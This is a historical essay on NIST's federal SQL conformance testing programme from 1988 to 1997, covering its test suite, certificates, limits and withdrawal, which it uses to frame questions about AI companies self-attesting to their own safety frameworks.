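# The end of federal SQL conformance testing and what it suggests for self-attested AI safety standards

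## Standards, conformance and who vouches for it

From 1988 to 1996, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial database products against the published standard for SQL, the language most business software uses to query databases. It issued certificates to products that passed, and federal purchasing rules required conformance. NIST announced its withdrawal in 1996 and formally ended the service on 1 July 1997. Since then, database vendors have reported for themselves how far their products conform. The episode is of some interest today because artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish safety standards for their models and mostly report for themselves whether they have met them.

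SQL began at IBM. Don Chamberlin and Ray Boyce published the first version in 1974 under the name SEQUEL. As Chamberlin (2024), in *50 Years of Queries*, recalls, they had in mind a user such as an urban planner or an insurance analyst, someone who needed answers from large volumes of data and did not want to become a programmer. Professional programmers turned out to be the main users, and SQL is still the most widely used query language. The databases it serves, relational databases, keep everything in tables. Whoever writes a query describes the rows wanted, and the database management system (the product that a vendor sells) works out how to find them. Against a table of employees called EMP, a query might read:

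```
SELECT NAME, SALARY
FROM EMP
WHERE HIRED = DATE '1993-06-02'
```

This query selects the name and salary of everyone hired on 2 June 1993. In a product whose DATE type holds only a calendar day, as the standard requires, the result is complete. Oracle's DATE type also holds a time of day, so the same query returns only employees whose hire date was stored with the time midnight and omits someone entered at nine in the morning. Neither product reports an error, so a program that gave correct figures on one system can give wrong ones on another without anybody noticing at first.

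Buyers want such queries to behave alike mainly so that they can change products. NIST's *Database Language SQL* (1993), the federal purchasing standard usually cited as FIPS 127-2, aimed to let programmers carry their skills from one project to the next and to let programs move cheaply between database systems, including when an agency replaced its current one. It required standard SQL for several kinds of application, including those likely to outlive the system they ran on and those that one office designed for others using different vendors' software. Michael Gorman, secretary since 1978 of the US committee responsible for the SQL standard, argued in *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?* (2001) that without enforced conformance, an agency that needs its systems to work together has to buy them all from one vendor, and the country ends up with "the Sybase Army, the IBM Navy". Vendors' interests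 partly conflict with buyers', because a customer whose programs depend on one product's peculiarities finds it expensive to leave.

### The SQL standards up to 1992

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted SQL as a standard in 1986, and it became an international standard a year later. Two revisions appeared before the federal tests ended.

- SQL-86 was a small language with two levels, and a number of vendors implemented it immediately.
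- SQL-89, also in two levels, added referential integrity: rules that stop a record in one table from pointing to a record that does not exist in another.
- SQL-92 was far larger and had three levels. Entry SQL was a minor enhancement of the 1989 standard. Intermediate SQL added date and time types, variable-length text, outer joins (which keep rows that have no match in the other table) and a good deal else. Full SQL added such things as temporary tables and integrity rules whose checking a program can postpone.

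Federal buyers had to require only Entry SQL. NIST also defined its own level, Transitional SQL, about halfway between Entry and Intermediate, because it expected that products meeting the Intermediate level might take some time to arrive. Winand notes in *SQL Conformance Levels* that a vendor claiming conformance to SQL-92 must name the level, and that most products conform only to Entry. Nearly all vendors applied for testing only at Entry level, so in Gorman's judgement their conformance to anything higher was unknown. The query above uses a date, and dates are not part of Entry SQL, so a product could hold a federal certificate and still answer it wrongly. From 1999, a single set of mandatory features, Core SQL, replaced the levels.

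### Standard, test suite, result and certificate

A standard is a document that sets requirements. A product conforms if it does what the standard requires, whether or not anyone has checked. Standards that define what counts as conforming usually do so in a conformance clause. Without that definition, according to NIST's *Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999), there can be no conformance testing.

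A test suite turns the requirements into tests that can be run. NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?* describes it as a combination of test software, procedures and documentation. The suite's developers break the standard down into simple assertions, write a test for each, and keep every test traceable to a statement in the standard. The product passes or fails each test, and a failure reveals a nonconformity, a single requirement that the product does not meet. Writing the suite is the most expensive part of a testing programme, which affects who is willing to pay for one.

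Conformance testing can prove that a product does not conform, but not that it does, since the fault may lie in a case that nobody tried. Testing every case is usually impractical. NIST gives the example of an operating-system standard with 37 error conditions, any of which can interfere with the detection of another. Trying every combination would take 2<sup>37</sup> tests, about 137 billion. Even a page with thirteen fields and three possible inputs in each allows 3<sup>13</sup>, or 1,594,323, cases. In *Standards Conformance Testing*, written at NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, Kemmerer (1988) thought mathematical proof of correctness the better approach because it is complete, but knew of no conformance programme able to offer it. She recommended that testers publish a list of what their tests do not cover. Confidence in a clean result should depend on what that list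 contains.

A test result records what passed and what failed, without committing anyone to a conclusion. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), testing does not include an attestation, though it can serve as the basis for one. A body issues a certificate after it reviews the results and decides that they meet its criteria. NIST uses the term "validation" for running an official test suite in the prescribed manner. This step is required for certification but can also be done on its own. Federal agencies buying SQL products could ask for either the test report or the certificate, and a report that lists failures may give a buyer more information than a certificate that only records success. Neither measures quality in the ordinary sense, since a slow or awkward product can still conform fully.

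### Attestation by supplier, buyer or independent body

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the vocabulary that most of this field uses. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are fulfilled. Kinds of attestation differ by the position of whoever makes the statement.

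- A first party provides the product, or is itself the thing under assessment. Its attestation is a declaration.
- A second party "has a user interest" in the product, as a purchaser does. The vocabulary has no word for its attestation.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Its attestation is certification, except where it vouches for the competence of a testing or certifying body, which is accreditation.

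An assessment by an outside consultant still counts as first-party if the consultant acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC's second-party category includes consumer advocacy organisations, central government purchasing offices, and regulators that implement product legislation to protect the public. NIST was independent of the database vendors, but it belonged to the government that was buying the databases, and it tested so that federal agencies could buy safely. On the 2020 definitions, its certificates look closer to second-party attestation than to certification, although everyone concerned called them certificates. It probably mattered more to readers of a certificate that the vendor had not written it.

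People in the database trade call a vendor's own claim of conformance "self-certification". An ISO/IEC guide advised against the term in 1996, the year of NIST's announcement. *Conformity assessment* (2004), an ISO/IEC standard on suppliers' declarations, repeats the advice because the term could be confused with what certification bodies do. "Self-attestation" is the safer term for a supplier's statement that no outsider has checked.

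To make a declaration in the ISO/IEC sense, a supplier must do more than put a sentence in a manual. The declaration must rest on the results of an appropriate assessment, such as testing or an audit, by the supplier or someone else. It must identify the product, list all the standards and options claimed, and state any limits on its validity, and a named person must sign it. The supplier must re-evaluate the claim when the design changes significantly, when the standard changes, or when information indicates that the product may no longer conform. ISO/IEC also recommend that someone other than the signatory review the assessment results. A supplier can meet all these conditions and still be wrong, but the buyer knows exactly what the supplier claimed and who is accountable for it.

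### Who pays for independent tests

Independent testing costs money, and Gorman describes two models for funding it, each named after an American organisation. Under the "Underwriters Laboratories" model, vendors pay an independent body to test their products because the public will buy only tested goods, liability insurers insist on testing, or wholesalers refuse to stock untested goods. Under the "Consumers Union" model, buyers fund the testing and receive the results. Gorman found neither model in use for SQL in 2001. No insurer or wholesaler was demanding tested databases, and no business was selling test results to database buyers.

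Both organisations still exist in some form. UL Solutions (2026), the company descended from Underwriters Laboratories, reported revenue above $3 billion for 2025 and more than 80,000 customers. Consumers Union, which received its charter in February 1936 according to Consumer Reports' *90 Years of Impact*, is now called Consumer Reports. Its *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness* reports spending of $33 million a year on product testing, with more than 2,300 products bought and tested in 2025. It buys every product it rates and takes no money from advertisers or corporations. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since UL Solutions also sells inspection, software and advice, but a ratio of roughly ninety to one suggests that testing is easier to fund when companies can pay for it.

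The drawback of vendor funding is that the tester depends on fees from the firms it judges. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent laboratory can still fall short of impartiality if it fears losing a client. Consumer funding removes that fear, but it depends on enough buyers paying for information that they can easily pass on to people who did not pay. This works for washing machines, but it is less clear whether it could work for a specialised product with a few thousand serious buyers.

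The federal programme fitted neither model neatly. Public money built the test suites, and vendors contributed through charges. Kemmerer records that programming-language compilers were tested for a fee, set to recover an investment that had already reached millions of dollars. Vendors that wanted SQL testing had to buy a licence for the test suite. The government's purchasing rule supplied the pressure that insurers and wholesalers exert in Gorman's first model. It gave vendors that wanted federal customers a reason to submit to the tests, but only as long as the government kept asking for them.

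### The question for AI safety standards

AI companies set out their safety standards mainly in safety frameworks, which are published statements of the dangerous capabilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will apply. A company usually writes its own framework, does much of the assessment and announces the result. In ISO/IEC terms, this is first-party assessment, regardless of how skilled the assessors are.

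According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's declaration is the usual choice when the consequences of nonconformity are low, when suitable penalties exist for selling nonconforming products, or when such products can be taken off the market. NIST adds that testing tends to be more formal for more critical applications. SQL was a fair candidate for a supplier's declaration, since a false claim of conformance costs the buyer money and a patient buyer can discover the fault by running queries. But a false claim about an AI model's safety could harm people who never bought anything and had no means of checking, which on these criteria is a reason for more outside scrutiny than databases ever received.

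The criteria cannot predict how companies behave once nobody independent is checking, but the database industry offers an unusually long record of this. If vendors' claims drifted from fact after independent testing of a precise technical standard lapsed, should one expect the same of AI safety standards that companies attest to themselves? The answer depends first on how large the conformance gap in databases became, meaning the difference between what vendors claimed to meet and what others found when they looked. It also depends on whether the end of testing caused that gap, since the SQL standard was growing quickly in the same years, and on whether AI companies face any pressure that database vendors did not.

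## How NIST tested SQL products, 1988 to 1996

The federal tests of SQL products grew out of a purchasing rule, FIPS 127, first issued in 1987. It required standard SQL in relational database applications that federal agencies acquired or developed after 3 August 1988. NIST released its first tests the same month, for vendors and buyers to run themselves. It opened a formal testing service in April 1990, according to the *User's Guide for the SQL Test Suite, Version 6.0* (Plater, Gallagher and colleagues, 1996), the manual for the last version of the tests.

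### The purchasing rule

NIST revised the rule twice. FIPS 127-1, of February 1990, made the integrity rules of the 1989 standard an option that an agency received only if it asked. FIPS 127-2, dated 2 June 1993, made them compulsory, along with smaller additions such as a set of more than seventy-five status codes to replace the old mechanism's three. It took effect on 3 December 1993, which gave vendors who met the old rule six months to comply with the new one. FIPS 127-2 covered databases that an agency built or leased as well as those it bought.

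FIPS 127-2 required Entry-level products to include a "flagger", a facility that warns when a program uses anything outside Entry SQL. The SQL standard did not require this of Entry-level products. It lets a conforming product offer extra features, so a programmer can come to depend on one vendor's extensions without noticing. NIST required the flagger for this reason, and it also told agencies to use nonstandard features only where the standard ones could not reasonably do the job.

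FIPS 127-2 required SQL products to conform, but let each agency choose when it needed proof. It gave three options: Delayed Validation, Prior Validation Testing and Prior Validation. NIST tested compilers, the programs that translate programming languages into machine instructions, under similar arrangements. According to NIST's *Validated Products List, 1993 No. 1* (1993), a compiler vendor whose customer allowed delay only had to show a letter from NIST scheduling the tests, so the customer took a good deal on trust. SQL vendors probably did much the same. NIST also advised agencies, before they set deadlines, to check which SQL products had been tested, so as not to restrict competition unduly. This gave agencies a reason to be lenient when few products had passed.

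An agency head could waive the rule altogether if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. The agency then had to explain the decision in writing, send a copy to NIST, notify a committee in each house of Congress and publish a notice in the Federal Register.

### The test suite

The SQL Test Suite went through six main versions. Plater and colleagues give its history as follows.

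| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | August 1988 | First public release, for programs in COBOL, FORTRAN and C |
| 1.2 | May 1989 | More SQL features; Pascal |
| 2.0 | In use from April 1990 | Optional integrity rules; software for running official validations |
| 3.0 | Official from July 1992 | Ada; corrections to the 1989 standard |
| 4.0 | Official from January 1994 | All the features of Entry SQL |
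| 5.0 | By 1995 | Transitional SQL |
| 6.0 | 31 December 1996 | Intermediate SQL, with tests donated by groups in Britain and Greece |

NIST aimed to write a simple test for every general rule in the standard and to cover all of its syntax. Its staff wrote the original tests as short C programs containing SQL statements, and NIST software translated these into the other languages. Each of five languages could call SQL in two ways, so the suite had ten variants. An eleventh covered SQL typed directly at a terminal, where a person had to judge the results by eye. Version 6.0 of the suite had 5,887 files. It contained up to 849 test cases, depending on the interface, and 660 for the terminal variant. A vendor seeking the usual Entry SQL certificate faced fewer test cases. A sample report in the manual lists 486 for each programming language, including 40 or 50 that did not apply.

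Many of the tests use the same three tables, STAFF, PROJ and WORKS, which hold 23 rows in total. The tables contain only text and whole numbers because all the programming languages could handle those. Because NIST knew what was in the tables, it could write the correct answer into each test, and the program could check its result against that answer.

A test run had five steps.

1. The tester loads the schema files, which set up the users and define the tables.
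2. A few programs put data into the main tables. Any later program that changes this data has to restore it.
3. The tester runs the test programs, in almost any order. Each compares the product's response with the right answer and writes "pass" or "fail" into a table called TESTREPORT.
4. The tester loads reference tables describing the tests, and enters the SQL level and the programming languages for which the vendor claims conformance.
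5. Report programs print a list of problems (tests that failed or left no result), a list of every result, and the totals.

TESTREPORT was stored in the database under test, so the product recorded and totaled its own test results. NIST used this reporting step as a further test. The reporting programs were written in standard SQL, and if a product could not run them unaltered, this had to be declared as a nonconformity. NIST also supplied control totals for the common cases. If a product's totals differed from these, one possible explanation was that it had processed the reporting queries incorrectly.

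Vendors did most of the preparation. They wrote the scripts that drove the tests on their own machines, ran everything in advance and sent the testing laboratory a file listing each change they wanted to make to NIST's programs. For the official run, the laboratory's staff could bring a marked copy of the suite to distinguish it from the one the vendor had practised on. The test cases were the same in both copies, so a vendor that had prepared properly knew its result before the staff arrived. In NIST's experience, the programs typically took three hours to compile and half an hour to run.

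### One test in detail

Test 0001 checks whether a product can sort results in descending order. The WORKS table records how many hours each employee spends on each project, and the test asks for everyone working on project P2:

```
SELECT EMPNUM, HOURS
FROM WORKS
WHERE PNUM='P2'
ORDER BY EMPNUM DESC
```

Four employees qualify. A conforming product returns E4 with 20 hours, then E3 with 20, E2 with 80 and E1 with 20. The program reads these rows through a cursor, which returns one row of a result at a time, and counts them. In the sample printout that Plater and colleagues reproduce, the program then prints the last employee number it read and the row count beside the expected values, E1 and 4. Both match, so the program records a pass.

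A product that sorted in ascending order would finish on E4 and fail. But if the verdict rests on those two values alone, as the printout suggests, a product that returned E4, E2, E3, E1 would pass, and so would one that got somebody's hours wrong. NIST knew that most of its early tests checked only some of the expected results, because checking all of them took considerably more programming. Plater and colleagues thought this was good enough for finding nonconformities, though perhaps less so for finding bugs. From Version 5.0 onwards, the new tests checked more thoroughly. The distinction between nonconformities and bugs is reasonable up to a point, since a vendor that had never implemented descending order would almost certainly fail Test 0001, while one that had implemented it badly might pass.

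### How NIST counted nonconformities

Sometimes a product could not run NIST's programs as written, so the tester had to change them. NIST allowed changes to anything the standard leaves to the vendor, such as how a user logs in. Other changes generally counted as nonconformities.

Standard SQL does not require a semicolon after each statement in a schema definition, and it lets the author of a table declare a column unique, meaning that no two rows may share a value, with the single word UNIQUE. Some products required the semicolons, and some also required a separate command, CREATE UNIQUE INDEX, to make a column unique. Both nonconformities were common enough that NIST supplied ready-made altered schema files. The manual's example script for Oracle Version 6 loads the file with both alterations, while the scripts for Unify and Digital's Rdb load the standard one.

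Plater and colleagues also give the example of an imaginary product, "BugFreeDB", tested with COBOL programs. The vendor submits its list of changes, and the laboratory sends back a corrected version.

| What the product needs | Vendor's classification | Laboratory's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| User names of no more than eight characters | Left open by the standard | Accepted |
| A longer workload in one test of simultaneous users | Approved change | Accepted |
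| A vendor-specific declaration in place of SQLCODE, the variable that reports whether a statement succeeded | Left open by the standard | Nonconformity |
| A semicolon where COBOL programs should have END-EXEC | Syntax deficiency | Nonconformity |
| No number ending in a decimal point | Syntax deficiency | Nonconformity |
| Removal of a test that combines UNION and UNION ALL | Deleted test | Deleted test, which then shows up as missing |

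The vendor in this example discloses everything but misclassifies one item in its own favour, and the laboratory reclassifies it. NIST invented the case but presumably had real ones in mind, since the manual warns elsewhere that this same substitution for SQLCODE is a nonconformity. A vendor reporting on itself could make the same mistake in good faith, with nobody to correct it.

The count covered kinds of departure, regardless of how often each occurred. BugFreeDB's semicolons require a change to every COBOL program in the suite and the decimal point affects only one, but each counts once. The printed reports did not give the number directly, so someone had to go through the log and decide what each problem meant. The manual's sample report shows 15 problems among 1,944 results in four language interfaces. Six are probably harmless: two belong to tests that a person has to check by eye,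 and four to a test of whether the flagger notices a nonstandard command, which a product passes by default if it does not support the command. Another four come from a single test of whether closing the same cursor twice produces an error.

### Certificates, reports and expiry dates

Every tested product received a Validation Summary Report, and those that passed all the required tests also received a certificate. NIST published the results in its Validated Products List, which had a section on SQL products by 1991 and appeared quarterly by 1993. The list also covered compilers, graphics software, encryption devices and other products. NIST has continued testing encryption devices.

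NIST's 1993 list included compilers that held a current certificate, but for SQL it included products that had a registered test report. A report could record failures, so a listed SQL product had not necessarily passed every test. Each entry was a short extract giving the vendor, the product and its version, the number of the full report and an expiry date. A buyer who wanted details had to obtain the full report.

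Certificates expired, so vendors had to come back. A compiler stayed on the list only if it had been officially tested within the past twelve months. A compiler with nonconformities could still hold a certificate, provided that the vendor corrected them and had it retested within a year. If the same errors remained, NIST removed the compiler. Ada compilers were an exception and had to pass every applicable test. NIST could extend a certificate without retesting if the last test had found no errors, no new version of the tests had come out, and the vendor certified in writing that it had changed nothing. For SQL, FIPS 127-2 let the purchasing agency set the deadline for corrections.

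A certificate covered a product on a particular computer and operating system. Vendors sold their products for dozens of combinations, and testing each one officially would have been slow and expensive, so NIST accepted the vendor's word for some of them. In the 1993 list, Digital's COBOL compiler appears with one tested machine, a VAX 8800, followed by a long column of other VAX models on which Digital had certified that the compiler gave the same test results. NIST reserved the right to ask for the evidence. On the SQL list, the equivalent entries were called "vendor-tested ports", a port being a version of a product adapted to another system.

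The programme allowed a restricted form of self-attestation from early on. The vendor ran NIST's tests and claimed that one version of its product behaved like another version that an outsider had examined. A buyer with the same test suite could detect a false claim within a day or so. Buyers have to trust a vendor much more when it only states in a manual that its product conforms to SQL and there is no tested version to compare.

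### What the lists recorded

In October 1995, NIST's *Validated products list, 1995 no. 4* (Johnson and Himes, 1995) contained about 26 SQL entries from five vendors. All were at the Entry SQL level, and none had nonconformities.

On earlier lists, NIST marked some products as having nonconformities, including COBOL compilers from Amdahl, Bull, Control Data and Hewlett-Packard in January 1993. These large companies had good reason to want a clean result, and COBOL was a mature, well-understood language, yet independent testing still seems to have found errors in their compilers. The SQL list of 1995 might have been clean because database vendors had corrected their faults by then, which would be a success for the programme, or because vendors with faults had let their reports lapse, and the list alone doesn't show which.

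The 26 SQL entries probably represent fewer than 26 products, because some products were likely listed more than once. In the 1993 list, one version of Sun's C compiler has five entries because Sun had it tested on five computers.

The vendors on the 1995 list had chosen to be tested. They wanted federal customers, had bought a licence for the test suite and could see in advance whether they would pass. Some vendors may never have applied because they sold nothing to the government, and others may have tried the tests privately, disliked the results and kept quiet. A product could also drop off the list because its report had expired, even if it was as good as before. And customers often run a different version from the one the vendor submitted. The list is evidence that five vendors could bring at least some of their products into line with Entry SQL, as far as the tests could detect, while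 federal buyers were asking for it. It can't fairly be compared with the whole industry's claims in later years, because it covers only vendors that volunteered.

### What a pass left open

NIST warned against reading too much into a pass. Plater and colleagues wrote that it would be incorrect for a vendor to claim conformance to FIPS 127-2 "simply by virtue of correct performance of these tests". Buyers could reasonably treat a pass as support for a claim the vendor had other grounds for, such as having designed the product from the standard and tested it independently. Plater and colleagues also wrote that nobody could get a good product by "fixing the product" until it passed. The warning was probably necessary, since every vendor had the tests and NIST assumed that many were using them for their own routine checks, which the tests were not really intended for.

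NIST let vendors switch on standard behaviour for the tests, though it thought it "very desirable" that this be the default. Vendors could switch it on all at once, in an "ANSI mode", or feature by feature, with settings in a configuration file, in the installation or in the test programs themselves. The manual's sample script for Rdb includes an option called "ansi_auth". A customer who installed such a product with its ordinary settings might therefore not get the behaviour that had been certified. This could matter even to a careful buyer if the vendor passed the conformance tests in one mode and demonstrated the product's speed in another. NIST saw this problem and suggested that agencies making large purchases could insist on the same settings for both.

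The suite did not measure speed, although NIST recognised that it was often critical to a purchase. Tables with 23 rows put no strain on a database. FIPS 127-2 also set minimum capacities, such as handling fifteen table references in one SQL statement, which applied to federal purchases unless the agency specified otherwise. NIST wrote tests for these minimums, but a product could fail those tests and still receive its certificate. A buyer who relied on the certificate alone could therefore end up with a product that did not meet the default terms of the contract.

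Some tests were deliberately lenient, and a database could conform even if it froze for longer than customers would like. In thirteen pairs of programs, two users work on the same data at once, and in some of them each user ends up waiting for the other, which is called deadlock. If both screens showed nothing for fifteen minutes at the point where deadlock was expected, the tester was to cancel the programs and record a pass. The standard does not require a product to resolve deadlocks, only that any work that finishes has the same result as if the users had taken turns.

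A few passes were not evidence that a product conformed. Certain error codes are hard to provoke, and a test program that could not provoke its error recorded a pass anyway. One such program tries to overflow a counter by creating a text column 33,000 characters long. FIPS 127-2 did not require products to support columns that long. If a product cannot create one, the program never gets to test the overflow, and the product still passes. Plater and colleagues admitted that they needed to "build a better mouse trap" and invited readers to send one. They described several other weaknesses just as openly in the manual's design notes.

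The largest omission was everything above Entry SQL. Version 5.0 included the first tests for Transitional SQL, which covered features such as dates and times, and many of these features did not yet exist in any product that NIST knew of. NIST added tests for Intermediate SQL on 31 December 1996, six months before the service ended, and never tried to test Full SQL. For most of the programme's life, then, there was no official test of vendors' claims about most of the 1992 standard, so conformance above Entry level was already largely self-attested before 1997.

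### The dispute over defects in the tests

All these gaps could let a nonconforming product pass. In 2002, Peter Gulutzan, co-author of a reference book on the 1999 SQL standard, alleged a different problem, that products had to violate the standard to pass some of NIST's tests. If he was right, passing those tests was evidence of nonconformity, and the programme gave vendors a reason to depart from the standard. People who replied to him said that corrections to the tests had been issued.

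The manual makes both positions plausible. Plater and colleagues assumed that the suite contained errors, including misreadings of the standard, and asked testers to report any they found. The standard also changed. Official corrections adopted in 1995, for example, renamed a component that Ada programs use to work with SQL, so a test that required the old name would then have penalised a vendor for following the corrected standard. NIST added tests for that change but acknowledged that many of its older programs still cited the 1989 standard, because updating and retesting them would have delayed the release by several months.

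NIST distributed its corrections in a separate maintenance file, which the tester had to apply to every program before running it. In an official validation, the laboratory checked that the vendor had the latest file. Anyone who downloaded the suite later and ran it without applying the corrections would have used the uncorrected tests. Both Gulutzan's criticism of the programs and his critics' defence of the validations may therefore be correct. That defence is weaker for errors that nobody had reported before the service closed, because NIST promised to maintain Version 6.0 only "as resources allow".

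Even if the charge is correct, the certificates still had some value, because a handful of bad tests among several hundred would not affect most of a product's results. Because the suite was public, an outsider could find fault with it five years after the service had ended. A vendor's private tests may contain just as many mistakes, but outsiders cannot check for them.

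## Why NIST withdrew and what was meant to replace it, 1996 to 1998

NIST released the last and largest version of its SQL tests on 31 December 1996 and closed the testing service six months later, so accounts differ on whether the programme ended in 1996 or 1997.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1996 | Press reports say that NIST will stop writing standards and concentrate on tests |
| By September 1996 | NIST announces that it will hand SQL testing to industry and standards groups early the next year |
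| 31 December 1996 | NIST releases Version 6.0 of the SQL Test Suite |
| 20 February 1997 | IBM, Informix, Oracle and Sybase ask NIST to reconsider |
| 8 April 1997 | NIST gives formal notice in the Federal Register |
| 1 July 1997 | The SQL validation service ends |
| 8 February 2005 | The withdrawal of FIPS 127-2 itself takes effect |

In *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?*, Gorman writes that NIST had finished dismantling its data management standards programme by the end of 1996. He may have meant that NIST had stopped writing new tests after Version 6.0 and was reducing its role in the standards committees. The testing service stayed open until the summer of 1997.

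### NIST's reasons

The first reports could have led database vendors to expect more testing. Route Fifty's *Don't expect to see new federal IT standards* (1996) reported that senior officials wanted NIST's computer experts to stop devising standards and specialize in conformance testing. Shukri Wakid, acting director of one of NIST's computing laboratories, said that "the test is really the standard".

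It became clear over the summer that NIST wanted to work on different tests. Wakid told a House subcommittee that the agency was turning from standards for "maturing technologies" to "open, pre-competitive tests and test methods" (Nextgov, *NIST forms new Information Technology Laboratory*, 1996). Developers can use pre-competitive tests while a technology is still taking shape. NIST likewise said the new laboratory would research tests for technologies in the early stages of development. SQL fell outside this work because it had been a standard for ten years and had a world market worth billions of dollars.

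On 25 June 1996, industry witnesses told the same subcommittee that NIST was valuable as an independent, neutral body that could evaluate conformance to standards, work that NIST was already preparing to give up in part. Members of both parties also praised the agency, according to *Further Developments* (1996), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics.

Mark Skall, who ran NIST's conformance testing division, defended the decision that September in Route Fifty's *NIST draws fire to plans to halt testing*. He thought it was "time to move on to more pertinent things" and wanted NIST's technical staff to work on leading-edge tests. Tighter budgets had also forced the agency to choose. The existing tests would stay free on the World Wide Web, and NIST would help people use them.

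Gorman later dismissed cost as a pretext. By his figures the programme cost only about $600,000 a year, and vendors paid NIST to run the tests. But NIST was in some political danger. In January 1996, the Computing Research Association reported that NIST wanted to merge its two computing laboratories to protect them from another attack by Representative Dick Chrysler, who had been trying to abolish the Department of Commerce. The merger went ahead, with Wakid as director of the combined laboratory. Such pressure probably explains why NIST felt it had to drop something, but not why it chose SQL testing. Its stated preference for newer technologies seems enough to explain that choice.

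NIST's *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997) gives only that preference as the reason and does not mention money. NIST presented the end of SQL testing as settled, but it invited comments before deciding whether to end testing for COBOL, Fortran, C and the POSIX operating-system standard on 30 September 1997. By that September, it had extended testing to December 1997 for C and POSIX and to September 1998 for COBOL and Fortran. It was still validating C compilers in November 1998. NIST gave SQL no extension and did not explain why it treated SQL differently.

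### Two new laws

Shortly before, the Information Technology Management Reform Act of 1996 had repealed the Brooks Act of 1965 and given individual agencies much more freedom in buying computers. The Brooks Act had put these purchases under the central control of the General Services Administration and made the Department of Commerce responsible for standards. NIST had issued FIPS 127-1 under the part of federal property law that the Brooks Act added. NIST's *Validated Products List* cites, in its introduction, the purchasing regulations that told agencies when they could require testing. Those regulations also depended on the Brooks Act.

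The repeal weakened the administrative support for the SQL rule but did not abolish the rule. Under the new act, the Secretary of Commerce could still approve federal computer standards, and FIPS 127-2 remained in force. However, the General Services Administration stopped publishing the index where agencies had found ready-made contract wording for each standard, so NIST had to take over that task in its *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS PUBS) Index* (1997).

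The other law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, directs agencies to use technical standards written by voluntary consensus bodies, such as ANSI's committees. NIST concluded that it should write federal standards only where no suitable voluntary standard existed. This was a fair argument for withdrawing FIPS 127-2, which mostly adopted a standard ANSI had already published, but a weaker one for ending testing, because ANSI did not check products against its standard. An agency could have cited ANSI's standard directly and still asked for a certificate.

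Neither law stopped NIST from testing. It continued to test encryption products throughout, arguing that the government had a compelling need for security. The two laws made it easier for NIST to stop testing SQL, but NIST made that decision itself.

### Gorman's objections

Gorman was the most persistent critic. He was secretary of the SQL committee and ran a consulting firm with many smaller companies among its clients. Small vendors had more to lose than large ones if buyers could no longer tell whose product met the standard. In May 1996 he wrote an article for the *Washington Post*, which turned it down as too technical.

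In the article, Gorman predicted fewer vendors, higher costs and more proprietary features. He argued that vendors had no motive to test themselves fully or to police one another, and that only the federal government, as the largest buyer, had one. Without tests for new features, an agency could not tell which were peculiar to one vendor and might become locked in without noticing. If it avoided new features altogether, it would be left with the database technology of the 1980s. Five years later, he judged that there were fewer vendors and more proprietary features, as he had predicted, but he could find no price records to check whether costs had risen.

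By September, Gorman had estimated that each SQL test took two weeks and about $4,000 to develop, so agencies would have to spend about $1.2 million to create 300 of them. But NIST was giving its tests away, so nobody needed to write those 300 again. At Gorman's rate, the 849 test cases in Version 6.0 would have cost about $3.4 million to develop. His estimate is more useful as a guide to the cost of extending the tests as the standard grew, and NIST offered no help with that work.

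He also worried that people would alter the tests once no single body controlled them. The fear was reasonable, because NIST's laboratory staff had spent much of their time ruling on such changes. He pointed out that certificates had reduced formal protests from losing bidders, because an agency could show that the winner had passed. "If NIST goes out of this business I don't care," he said, as long as somebody in government did the testing.

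His most striking evidence was an economic study that NIST had commissioned. In 2001 he said it showed savings of about $35 million from a programme that cost about $600,000. *The Role of Government in IT Standards* (Gorman, 2004) put average savings in federal purchasing at $30 million a year and spending at about $600,000 a year. The study is almost certainly Michael Marx and Albert Link's *Economic Assessment of the NIST Conformance Test Program for Database Language SQL* (1995), which NIST lists among its planning reports.

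Either version implies that each dollar spent saved agencies fifty dollars or more. Yet NIST later quoted a social rate of return of 41% for its 1995 work on software conformance, presumably from this same study, which is good but far below fifty to one. Part of the difference is that agencies' savings can come at vendors' expense. If competition forces vendors to cut their prices by $30 million, agencies save $30 million but vendors lose most of it, so the country gains much less. The study is decent evidence that SQL testing was worth what it cost. Gorman's ratio measures what the government saved as a customer, which was a good reason for the government to keep paying, but it overstates the benefit to the country as a whole.

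### The vendors' letter of February 1997

Gorman had noted in May 1996 that the two biggest database vendors, which together held 75% of the market, were "silently sitting on the side lines". He wondered whether they were waiting for the tests to disappear before releasing features that would tie customers to their products.

Nine months later, executives of IBM, Informix, Oracle and Sybase objected publicly in a signed letter and position paper dated 20 February 1997. Microsoft did not sign. *The Role of NIST in SQL Standardization* (Wills, Saranga and colleagues, 1997) claims that the signers represented more than 85% of a world market of over $20 billion. If both market shares are roughly right, the two silent companies were almost certainly among the four that signed.

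The vendors argued that a standard matters only if the people who depend on it can verify that products conform, and they described vendors' own opinions on the subject as "possibly self-serving". They thought it just as important for somebody neutral to interpret the standard. The SQL standard sets no minimum number of tables, for example, so a useless database limited to one table could in theory conform. NIST had filled such gaps by setting minimum sizes. The vendors doubted that buyers would see any new host for the tests as being as free of influence as NIST, or expect it to survive if the company supporting it ran into trouble.

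They also warned that a federal agency without a tested standard to cite would be tempted to copy its requirements from one vendor's sales literature, and other vendors would then have to protest or sue. Companies in other countries, such as Japan, might claim to follow the standard without anyone checking, and American vendors would lose an advantage.

Their best argument addressed NIST's main reason for leaving. Wills and colleagues agreed that SQL had reached a certain maturity, but the committees were then drafting its next version, SQL3, in eight parts. SQL3 was to add objects, procedures and support for data such as images and sound, and little was known about how to test a database with such features. By NIST's own criterion, this was an emerging technology. The vendors added, with some irritation, that NIST was itself picking winners by leaving SQL for fields that had no standards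 yet. NIST could best have replied that the companies selling these features could afford to pay for the tests.

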